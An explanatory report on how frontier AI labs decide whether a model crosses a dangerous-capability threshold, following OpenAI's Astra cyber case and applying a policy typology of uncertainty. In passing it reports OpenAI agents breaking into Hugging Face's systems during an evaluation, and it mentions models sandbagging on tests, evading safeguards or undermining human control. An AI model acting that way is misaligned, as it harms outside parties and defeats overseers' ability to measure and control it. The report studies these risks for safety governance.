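# Where the uncertainty sits in dangerous capability evaluation decisions

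## What does a lab decide when it tests a model for dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, things that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests on their own models before release and sometimes during training. They rarely want to remove these abilities, because skill in biology can speed up a cure as well as make a weapon easier to build, and skill at finding software flaws helps both defenders and intruders. This dual use is a recurring theme in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A developer therefore needs to know when an ability has become too strong for ordinary safeguards.

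A safety framework is a company's published rules for this testing and for the safeguards that the results require. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing non-profit METR, covers twelve companies that have one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean firm Naver. Most of the twelve describe levels of ability that would pose severe risk and compare test results with those levels.

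Those levels are capability thresholds, and the lab has to decide whether a model has crossed one. This is a narrower question than whether the model is dangerous, but crossing a threshold triggers new requirements. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has two levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as capability that could open new ones. At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At Critical, it also needs them during development, and its guideline is to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

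Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches neither these nor a lower set of "tracked" levels is considered an acceptable risk and may go ahead. If a model reaches a critical level, the company must write a safety case, which is an argument, open to challenge, that its precautions have reduced the risk enough.

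Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes looser commitments. For each threshold, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the protections the company plans for itself and a more demanding set for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on whether its models have crossed the thresholds and whether their benefits justify the remaining risk.

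### Which rules are in force

Anthropic's policy is the newest of these documents and the most often revised. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, the fifth version in under five months. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, and that was still the latest version listed on its website in late July.

OpenAI has two documents that define severe harm differently. The *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (15 April 2025), contains the company's own thresholds and procedures. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (28 May 2026) explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When it published the second document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the first "remains the foundation" of its approach. In the *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave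 injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework* to cover training as well as release. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported the change as a rewrite. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

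### From threat model to verdict

Astra is a good case to follow because OpenAI published how it reached its finding. An assessment chain is the series of steps from a description of a danger to a decision about a model. For Astra, the danger was cyberattack.

The chain starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. In OpenAI's threat model for the most capable cyber models, someone acting alone could use such a model to hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds a second route, in which the model takes unauthorised actions without anyone intending harm.

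The company derives the capability threshold from the threat model and usually states it in words. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, neither of which contains a number. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is that it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

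Other thresholds are based on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated alternative. The alternative has to be stated because the amount of uplift depends on it. For its cyber threshold, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as the alternative. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would.

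No one can check a threshold like this directly, since that would mean attacking real critical systems. Testers instead use a proxy task, a safe, measurable substitute for the harmful activity. One proxy for Astra was ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must develop attacks from flaws that are already public. OpenAI also built an internal version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Neither proxy fully tests the threshold, which is about flaws nobody knows of yet.

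The lab also has to get the model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. This is called elicitation. A model that has learned to refuse hacking requests would do badly on a hacking test even if it were capable of hacking. OpenAI therefore tests at the highest settings, with a version of the model that almost never refuses, and with the best available scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps. The aim is to match what the attacker in the threat model could extract, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. Astra's published scores come from the access tier meant for defensive security work, not from the default product.

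Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. OpenAI did not rely on that score because the test material might have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. It therefore built an internal version of the benchmark. On that version, Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

A score is hard to interpret unless the lab has said what would count as high. For its automated tests, OpenAI sets indicative thresholds, which are results fixed in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold. Google DeepMind calls these "alert thresholds". It sets them slightly early, so that a model triggers an alert before it can cross the capability threshold between two rounds of testing, and it may base them on expert opinion as well as scores. Anthropic fixes no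 such results in its policy because, it says, it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle the question. OpenAI's account of Astra gives no indicative threshold for either benchmark, so an outsider cannot tell how far the model exceeded it. OpenAI also notes that, on some tests, a poor result can help rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but a good result does not establish that it has.

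The last step is what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". For Astra, the evidence included work by human experts, who tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it chained new flaws together so that opening a web page was enough to run commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control. These results are much closer to the threshold's wording than any benchmark score, and they probably deserve more weight. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples are few, so someone had to judge that success on these implied success on the rest.

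On 7 August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met that level, the first model it had placed there. Two days later, it released Astra with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026). Crossing the threshold had led to a second judgement, about whether the safeguards were good enough to release the model, and OpenAI decided that they were.

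Uncertainty can arise at any of these steps. Policy analysts have a typology that classifies it by where it arises, how deep it is and whether better knowledge could remove it.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, the test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, and it later advises on the safeguards. It makes recommendations, but the final decision belongs to what OpenAI calls its Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness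 team, the staff behind this process, in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains.

At Anthropic, in-house experts write the risk assessment and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much the same risk anyway, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve it.

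Google DeepMind's framework leaves "the appropriate governance function" to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, without naming who that is. A short section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't say who takes part in them. One published commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update overall but finds this section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement. The criticism about internal judgement also applies to the other two companies, though less strongly. Outsiders may test the models or comment on the reports, but employees of the company that wants to release a model decide whether it has reached a threshold.

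### Two ways to get it wrong

The company can give a false all-clear by concluding that a model is below the threshold when it is above it. Any resulting harm falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision. The mistake can also be hard to undo. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger closely is that the harm would be immediate or irreversible, so for the dangers on its list, a correction after the harm occurs would be too late for some people. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards once it learns of the mistake, but a developer that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't, because anyone who has them may be able to remove the safeguards.

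A model can also cause harm before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents working through a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI responded mainly by strengthening containment, monitoring and alignment rather than revising a capability score. But the episode shows why a mistaken all-clear at the highest levels would matter inside the lab too.

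The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the company treats a model as over the threshold when it is not. Astra gives some idea of the disruption this would cause, although OpenAI found that alarm justified. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. A significant number of workloads sat idle until engineers had moved them to more secure environments, and OpenAI estimated the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored. Part of this disruption was due to the Hugging Face incident and not to the threshold, but the rest would have happened even if the experts had gone on to find nothing.

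Safety restrictions also affect customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious link to security. Some of those customers are defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses at a time of growing AI-driven attacks. A needless alarm about cyber capability can therefore reduce safety as well as lose money. Google DeepMind makes a similar trade-off when it recommends only moderate protection against theft for models at its cyber threshold. It reasons that stricter security would slow innovation, while automated defences could reduce the damage from a stolen model.

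OpenAI says it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, so every false all-clear lowers it. Precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, so every needless alarm lowers it. Without a better test, a developer can usually improve one only by worsening the other, because a lower indicative threshold catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. A needless alarm causes delays and complaints within weeks, while a false all-clear may go unnoticed until somebody misuses the model. OpenAI has sometimes chosen to risk a needless alarm by treating a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that it was.

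## What are the location, level and nature of an uncertainty?

A lab may be unable to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold for different reasons. If its test had too few questions, it can add more. If the questions had little to do with the danger, adding more of the same kind only measures the wrong thing more precisely. Policy analysts, who use models of rivers or air traffic to advise governments, face the same difficulty and for a long time had no common vocabulary for it. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) aimed to provide one.

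Walker and colleagues define uncertainty as "any departure from the unachievable ideal of complete determinism". This includes both lack of knowledge and chance that no amount of knowledge would remove. It also covers cases where research makes people less certain by showing that a process is more complicated than they thought. Walker and colleagues describe each uncertainty by where in the analysis it arises (its location), how deep it is (its level), and whether it comes from missing knowledge or from real variation in the world (its nature).

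### Location

The locations are parts of a model. For Walker and colleagues, a model can be a computer program or just a diagram of boxes and lines showing what someone believes causes what. Suppose a town wants to know whether its flood wall is high enough, and engineers build a model of the river to predict how high the water could rise.

The context is the boundary of the model, which covers what the engineers include and which question they try to answer. If they study only the river, their model may be faultless and still miss a flood caused by the town's drains backing up in a cloudburst. Walker and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a problem to help frame it from the start, partly because critics increasingly accuse experts of framing problems to suit the tools they already have.

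Inside the boundary, the engineers may have the wrong idea of how the river works, for instance by leaving out melting snow. Walker and colleagues call this model structure uncertainty and separate it from technical faults in the software or hardware. Their example of a technical fault is a bug in the early Pentium processor that produced wrong answers in a broad range of calculations.

Inputs come from outside the model. Some are forces that drive change, such as rain, which the town cannot control, or new building on the flood plain, which it can. Others are data about current conditions, such as land-use maps, which may be out of date.

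Parameters are the numbers that the engineers hold constant while the model runs. Some, like pi or the strength of gravity in the town, are beyond practical doubt. The engineers choose others from experience or calibrate them, which means adjusting a number, such as the rate at which soil soaks up water, until the model reproduces past floods. A model with many calibrated numbers can match past floods closely and still predict future ones badly if the flood records contain too little information to determine every number.

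All these errors accumulate in the model outcome, here the predicted water height. The engineers could measure the total error by comparing predictions with real floods, but policy models mostly deal with situations that have not happened yet.

### Level

The levels run from complete certainty, which nobody reaches, to total ignorance. Statistical uncertainty is the level nearest to certainty, and a probability or a margin of error describes it adequately. Walker (2011), in *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012*, gives an example from his years at the RAND Corporation in New York. Researchers there used fire alarms from 1967 to 1969 to predict how often an alarm from each street box in the Bronx would mean a burning building. They predicted less than 0.5 percent of the time for one box and almost 32 percent for another about three blocks away on the same street. In 1970, the two boxes sent about the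 same number of alarms, but the first signalled no burning buildings and the second signalled 25. The fire department could therefore send fewer crews to alarms from the first box.

The prediction worked because the pattern of alarms held steady over those years. Walker and colleagues apply the same condition to statistical uncertainty in general. An analyst who reports only a margin of error assumes that the model describes the world reasonably well and that the data resemble the cases the model will be applied to. If either assumption is wrong, that is a bigger problem than the margin of error.

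With scenario uncertainty, people can list what might happen but do not understand the causes well enough to estimate the probabilities. The flood engineers can calculate the water level both if the valley stays farmland and if it becomes a suburb, without knowing how likely either is.

Recognised ignorance is a deeper level of uncertainty, in which people know that they are missing something but have no sound basis for an estimate or even for a list of scenarios. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* gives the example of cancer-causing chemicals, where researchers have observed tumours at high doses and experts must judge whether those results hold at much lower ones. Further research can sometimes, but not always, resolve this kind of ignorance.

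People are in total ignorance of something when they do not know that they do not know it, so nobody can give a current example. RIVM/MNP (2003), then the Dutch environmental assessment agency, gives a past example in its guidance for analysts. Before physicists conceived of space-time, they could not have listed it as an uncertainty.

The level of an uncertainty affects how to plan for it. Walker and colleagues borrow a comparison between two expeditions. Captain Cook could chart his voyage round the world years in advance. Lewis and Clark, exploring the American West, knew that they would meet forks in the road but not where or when, so their plan had to allow for changes along the way. Treating a deep uncertainty as a shallow one can do harm. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, told Congress that he had found a flaw in his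 model of how the world works, despite 40 years of evidence in its favour. In Walker's reading, Greenspan had applied methods meant for known probabilities to a future that nobody could know.

### Nature

Walker and colleagues explain the two natures of uncertainty with a coin. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next throw, and this uncertainty is called variability. If the coin may be bent, the person also does not know how often it lands heads. This second uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge, and enough throws would reduce it.

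Variability and lack of knowledge often occur together. With the hospital records for Washington, D.C., in 2000, a statistician could describe exactly how much the weights of newborn babies varied. For the babies of 2020, still far in the future when Walker and colleagues wrote, the statistician would have faced the same kind of variation and also been unsure of the average weight and the spread. Variability can come from chance in nature, individual behaviour, the unpredictable course of a society or economy, and technological surprise.

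The distinction between epistemic uncertainty and variability helps in deciding what to fund, since more research may reduce epistemic uncertainty but may not reduce variability. But RIVM/MNP warns that the dividing line often reflects the researcher's choice, and that this choice can determine the outcome of an assessment.

### The matrix

Walker and colleagues combine location, level and nature in a table called the uncertainty matrix. Each row is a location. Three columns show the levels that an analyst can usefully report (statistical uncertainty, scenario uncertainty and recognised ignorance), and two show the natures. For each row, the analyst marks the columns that apply, often more than one. The flood engineers, for example, might have good statistics for this winter's rain but only scenarios for rain in 2060.

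A mark in the matrix does not show how much an uncertainty matters, because deep ignorance about a minor part of a model may be harmless. Judging the importance of each uncertainty requires further analysis of how it affects the result. The marks also go out of date as information arrives. Walker and colleagues want reviewers to fill in the matrix afresh in case the original team has overlooked something. They had not yet tried the matrix on a real case when they published it.

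### Ambiguity and other revisions

Other analysts soon altered the scheme. RIVM/MNP added columns for the strength of the evidence behind a statement and for how far the analysts' choices depended on values. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* describes a version with six characteristics, and claims only that it suits the paper's purpose and that other typologies may suit other purposes. *Classifying and communicating uncertainties in model-based policy analysis* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2010) reviewed the variants and merged them into a new framework.

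Their chief addition was a third nature, ambiguity, in which people frame the same facts differently. Dewulf (2012), in *Uncertainty of a third kind*, illustrates it with a dispute over the Guadiana river. Some people say there is too little water, since farmers need it and have a right to pump it. Others say too much is used, since farming disturbs a valuable wetland and some of the pumping is illegal. Both sides could agree on every measurement of the river and still disagree about what needs fixing. *Nine lives of uncertainty in decision-making* therefore treats ambiguity as a condition of a society, missing knowledge as a condition of a mind, and variability as a condition of the world. More research is unlikely to reduce ambiguity, so people have to bring their views of the problem closer together.

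The 2010 framework also redrew the levels. Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty Terminology*, list five:

1. People admit some doubt but do not measure it.
2. They can list the possibilities and give probabilities, which may be subjective.
3. They can rank the possibilities by likelihood but cannot say how much likelier one is than another.
4. They can list the possibilities but not rank them.
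5. They cannot list them, but accept that they may be surprised.

The third level is an improvement because experts who refuse to assign probabilities to two threats may still be confident about which is more likely. In a later textbook chapter, Marchau and colleagues went back to four levels and split the deepest in two, according to whether people can still describe many plausible futures or know only that they do not know. Their everyday examples include choosing a supermarket queue, which is a problem of probabilities, and leaving an umbrella in the car, which is a way of coping without them.

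The 2003 levels are detailed enough for capability evaluations, but the original two natures are not, because some disagreements about thresholds are cases of ambiguity, which neither nature covers.

### One more classification?

Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006), in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*, objected that many such classifications already existed and that this one was no more successful than the rest. Words like "uncertainty" and "ignorance" mean different things in different disciplines, and in their view Walker and colleagues had not examined how the people who build and use models understand them. The scheme also does not connect a type of uncertainty with a method for dealing with it. Listing uncertainties separately can also suggest that their effects add up, when in practice they interact.

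They also argued, more importantly for AI, that the scheme leaves out the step in which people turn a goal into a criterion and the criterion into something they can measure. Most of the effort in a capability evaluation goes into that step, getting from "severe harm" to a set of test tasks.

Six of the seven original authors replied in *Response to "To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined"* (Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues, 2006). They agreed that uncertainties interact and that someone has to analyse how. But they had meant the matrix as a tool for noticing and discussing uncertainties, and had kept the definitions broad so that several disciplines could use it. They conceded that this breadth makes the scheme hard to apply consistently. When experts used it on the risks of genetically modified crops, their answers varied widely, and it was hard to tell whether they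 disagreed about the crops or about what the terms meant. Asking the experts for their reasons helps somewhat. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues place the missing step under model structure, because anyone who replaces a description with a measurement assumes that the two are equivalent.

The critics seem to be right about usage. The abstract of *Identification and classification of uncertainties in the application of environmental models* (2010) reports that uncertainty analyses are rarely comparable because there are so many frameworks. That counts against using the matrix to compare uncertainties between labs, but much less against using it as a checklist, provided that every placement comes with a reason.

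### The assessment chain as the model

When the scheme is applied to dangerous capability evaluations, "the model" means the assessment chain, not the AI. The chain counts as a model because a diagram of steps is enough to meet the 2003 definition.

The placings in this table are this report's own. Walker and colleagues were not writing about AI.

| Source of doubt | Location | Level | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
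| Threat model choice | Context: it fixes which attackers, harms and routes the tests cover | Scenario: analysts can list plausible attacks but have little basis for odds | Mixed: analysts lack knowledge of attackers, and attackers can change their plans |
| Elicitation | Inputs: the later steps depend on the performance that testers manage to draw out | Recognised ignorance: testers know that an untried method might draw out more, but not how much more | Missing knowledge: the ability is already in the AI, and more work could reveal it |
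| Proxy tasks | Model structure: the lab assumes a relationship between success on the test and success at the harmful activity | Scenario: testers can describe ways in which success might not carry over, but cannot give odds | Missing knowledge: comparison with more realistic tasks could reduce the doubt |
| Thresholds | Parameters, in part: the lab fixes an indicative threshold before the test, but deciding how much harm is too much lies outside the scheme | Scenario, in part: several lines are defensible and none has a probability, while no level suits a choice of values | Ambiguity, with some missing knowledge: people differ over acceptable risk and also do not know where the danger begins |
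| Sampling error | Inputs: chance affects the scores that the later steps use | Statistical: repeated attempts show how widely scores vary | Variability: the AI may succeed at a task once and fail the next time |

No row has the model outcome as its location, because the outcome is the lab's finding, in which all five doubts accumulate.

Several of these placings are open to argument. For example, some researchers do put numbers on threats. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) expresses experts' doubts about nine cyberattack scenarios as probability distributions, then samples from them repeatedly to estimate the yearly risk. In almost every scenario, the estimates spread out as the AI's assumed capability rose. An analyst who trusts such estimates could call the uncertainty statistical and attribute it to missing knowledge. But the distributions only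 cover doubt within the nine scenarios. Doubt about whether these are the right nine is more troubling when a lab chooses what to test for. A lab that worries mainly about attacks nobody has thought to list should mark recognised ignorance as well.

Elicitation could be classed under parameters, since the lab picks a computing budget and a number of attempts and then holds them fixed. A broken tool in the scaffolding would be a technical fault, like the Pentium bug. The level is arguable too. If the threat model specifies an attacker with limited money and skill, testers can try the few set-ups that such a person could build, and the remaining uncertainty is closer to scenario uncertainty. Recognised ignorance is the better default because OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, and a lower bound alone doesn't show how far above it the true ability lies. The nature of the uncertainty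 is partly variability, since people may invent better tools after the model's release.

For proxy tasks, the location of the uncertainty follows the reply to Norton and colleagues. The gap would remain even if the test measured ability perfectly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability assessments measure what a model can do and cannot by themselves express the risk it poses. A reader could reasonably choose a deeper level of uncertainty. Testers who judge an attack on real infrastructure from success on a benchmark are reasoning beyond the range of their observations, as are experts who judge a low dose of a carcinogen from results at high doses. If the carcinogen case is recognised ignorance, the benchmark case may be too.

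The nature of even sampling error, the simplest of the five, is open to dispute. Whether an AI solves a task on its next attempt is a matter of variability, like a coin toss. Its average success rate, however, is an unknown fact that more attempts would estimate more precisely. Since labs usually care about the average, "missing knowledge" would also be a fair entry. Walker and colleagues use "sampling error" for any failure of a sample to represent the whole, but in the table it covers only chance variation in the results. Doubt about whether the tasks resemble the real danger belongs in the row for proxy tasks.

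The uncertainties in different rows also interact, as Norton and colleagues warned. Weak elicitation lowers a score, and a proxy task that is easier than the real activity raises it. These two errors might cancel out for one AI model but leave a large error for the next, and evaluators could not tell which had happened from the score alone.

### Analysts' doubts and decision-makers' doubts

Thresholds fit the 2003 scheme worst because Walker and colleagues designed it to cover the modeller's doubts and deliberately left out the policymaker's doubts about values. A modeller wants to know how far to trust the results. A policymaker also has to decide how much each result matters, for example how much environmental damage to accept for a given economic gain.

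In an AI company, the staff who run the evaluations are in the modeller's position, and the leaders who decide on release are in the policymaker's. A capability threshold involves both kinds of uncertainty. Whether a model at a given level could help a novice build a weapon is a factual question, which the matrix covers. How many deaths make a harm severe is a value judgement, and no experiment could show which of the two figures in OpenAI's documents is correct.

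Later versions of the scheme partly fill the gap. Marchau and colleagues count the weights that stakeholders give to different outcomes as a location, and *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (2025), which adapts the scheme to machines that combine software with physical parts, adds decision-making. Walker had already counted such weights as a location in his 2011 lecture. He attributed their inclusion to the 2003 paper, although he and his co-authors had set them aside there.

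*Nine lives of uncertainty in decision-making* also includes doubt about what other parties will do and about which rules apply. AI companies have such doubts too. When Anthropic's leaders consider the argument that competitors' models pose much the same risk anyway, they are partly guessing what those competitors will release.

The value judgments are easy to overlook because many of them are made before testing. In the policy process that Walker and colleagues describe, analysts estimate the outcomes, and then policymakers and stakeholders weigh them. An AI company does much of this weighing earlier, when it writes the threshold, and its testers take the threshold as given. They can report every doubt about their measurements and still leave out the disagreement over how much risk is acceptable, because they treat the framework as having settled it.

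## Does the threat model describe the danger that matters?

Testers who take a threshold as given also accept the threat model behind it. If the threat model describes the wrong attacker or omits a danger, the lab can do everything else well and still answer the wrong question.

A threat model involves at least five choices: who the attacker is, what resources the attacker has, which steps lead to the harm, which obstacle stops the attacker today, and how large the harm would be. Anthropic specifies all five for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons. The attacker is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. The steps run from designing the agent to spreading it. The obstacle is scarce expertise, because without AI the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The harm is at least comparable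 to that of COVID-19.

The obstacle that a threat model assumes largely determines the test. For this threshold, testers need to know whether the AI can replace a rare specialist. For Anthropic's other biological threshold, the attacker has roughly an undergraduate science degree and wants a weapon that already exists, so testers need to know whether the AI can guide a beginner. Testers could see a model do very well at guiding a beginner and still learn little about whether it can replace a specialist. If attackers mainly lack something else, such as materials or hands-on skill, neither test measures help with their main obstacle.

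The steps included in a threat model matter in the same way. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at each. It also tests whether the model can use relevant tools, for instance to order materials online. Chemical weapons belong to the same category, but OpenAI prioritizes the biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for both. The tests might therefore miss a model that is unusually skilled in chemistry but not in biology.

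The choice of attacker can change what counts as evidence. Google DeepMind normally assumes that outsiders may work harder than its own testers to bring out a dangerous ability. It drops this assumption for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into that than it does itself. Its own rate of progress can then serve as evidence alongside test scores. The company also sets aside misuse by its own staff, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient at its current misuse thresholds. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are stricter and include controls that would restrain even a developer's chief executive, but they apply to the threshold for automated research rather than to misuse thresholds.

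Attackers also change faster than frameworks do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns that Anthropic investigated in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. In the second, which Anthropic reported that November, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. A threat model built around unskilled criminals like the first attacker would not have covered the second campaign.

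Companies disagree about which of these attackers to plan for. In the 2025 frameworks that Jackson and colleagues compared, Amazon's cyber threshold concerns a moderately skilled person, while one of Microsoft's covers both a low-skilled attacker and a well-funded expert. Other frameworks leave it unclear who the attacker is, and Jackson and colleagues warn that a lab may then underestimate the risk by testing without an expert in mind.

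### Which threats the frameworks cover

The table compares the main threats in four documents from three companies. OpenAI appears twice because its own safety framework and its legal framework differ in what they cover.

| Threat | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
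| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds, for known and novel weapons | Tracked, with two thresholds | Three tiers | One critical level and one lower tracked level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No separate threshold | Research category | Named, with threat models still in development | Share the levels for chemical and biological weapons |
| Cyberattack | No separate threshold | Tracked, with two thresholds | Three tiers | One critical level |
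| Manipulation | No separate threshold | Dropped in 2025 | Covered, but exploratory and without graded tiers | One critical level, marked exploratory |
| Automated AI research | One threshold, which also names other fields of research | Tracked, with two thresholds | Part of "loss of control" | Two critical levels |
| AI that acts against its developer's wishes | One threshold | Several research categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | One tracked level, for stealth and awareness of its situation |

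OpenAI put Astra at its highest level because of what it could do to well-protected systems. Anthropic's column has no entry for cyberattack, so a model with the same skills would not cross any of its thresholds through hacking alone. The skills could still count indirectly, for instance if they helped a misaligned model commit sabotage. Anthropic reserves its policy for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and handles other concerns elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues found a description of dangerous cyber ability in an older version of the policy, and cyber risk tiers in a separate compliance document. Anthropic has therefore given the threat some attention that the threshold table does not show.

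OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is similar. OpenAI removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, saying that the risks did not meet its criteria, which include a very high bar for severe harm, and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. It planned to deal with them through limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A year later, its legal framework listed "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk, with election interference as an example. The two documents can be consistent even without new findings about persuasion, because the legal one sets a much lower bar for severe harm and also has to satisfy regulators.

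Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 revision divided safety and security experts. Some praised its clearer categories and attention to newer threats, such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas, although he added that other labs did some of the things he criticised. Both descriptions are accurate because OpenAI added some threats to the document and removed others, and people who weigh those threats differently will disagree about whether it improved.

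Beyond these three companies, coverage is more uneven. Unlike the others, Meta's framework includes the cyber threat of large-scale fraud, in which an AI grooms victims and moves the money. When Jackson and colleagues made their comparison, xAI had thresholds only for weapons of mass destruction and relied on a "basic refusal policy" for cyber misuse. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without setting a threshold for it.

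Jackson and colleagues think that most companies focus too much on spectacular new attacks and too little on common ones that AI makes cheaper. Their main example is phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many as five years earlier. But victims of phishing and spoofing reported little more than $70 million in losses to the FBI for 2024, and OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if most victims never report, phishing falls far short of that threshold, so its exclusion follows from the definition rather than from an oversight. Whether many small harms deserve as much attention as one enormous harm is a question about values.

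### Must a threat be measurable?

A risk must meet five criteria to become one of OpenAI's tracked categories. Someone must be able to describe a plausible route to the harm. The harm must be severe, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be one that people could not already cause without frontier AI. The risk must also be "measurable", meaning OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".

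There is a good case for this rule. Findings in a tracked category can delay a release or halt development. Without a relevant test, the company's leaders would have to rely on their own opinions, which are under commercial pressure, and outsiders would find it hard to show that the company had broken its promise. The words "closely track" also offer some protection against a lab adopting a convenient test that has little to do with the danger and then being reassured by the scores.

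Whether a danger can be measured depends on the state of testing as well as on the threat, so a danger that nobody can yet test for may still be serious. By OpenAI's own analysis, nuclear risks are likely to be "of substantially greater severity", yet the company moved them from its tracked list to a research category. One reason was that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which an AI cannot supply. This makes the threat seem less plausible. The other reason was that nobody can fully study the subject without access to classified information, which suggests the company would not know if it were wrong.

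Ease of testing influences other companies too, even without a formal rule. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because progress there is "more tractable to assess". Its stronger reason is that faster AI research would speed up all the other threats. Still, those evaluations would not detect a model that transformed weapons research before it transformed AI research.

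OpenAI puts threats that fail its test into research categories, for which it promises to develop threat models and evaluations and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. Some of these categories already have consequences. For example, if a model might deliberately underperform in evaluations, OpenAI says it may assume a cautious upper bound on the model's true ability. But research categories have no High or Critical thresholds, and OpenAI doesn't commit to measuring them at every release.

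Google DeepMind found a way to include a threat that is hard to measure. Its tracked level for stealth applies when, given a model's abilities, the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control without extra precautions. The company then assesses the risk periodically. Under this wording, the lack of a convincing test leads to more scrutiny, whereas under OpenAI's criterion it can lead to less. The drawback is that a vague worry may trigger the level, which is perhaps why Google DeepMind gives it milder requirements than its critical levels.

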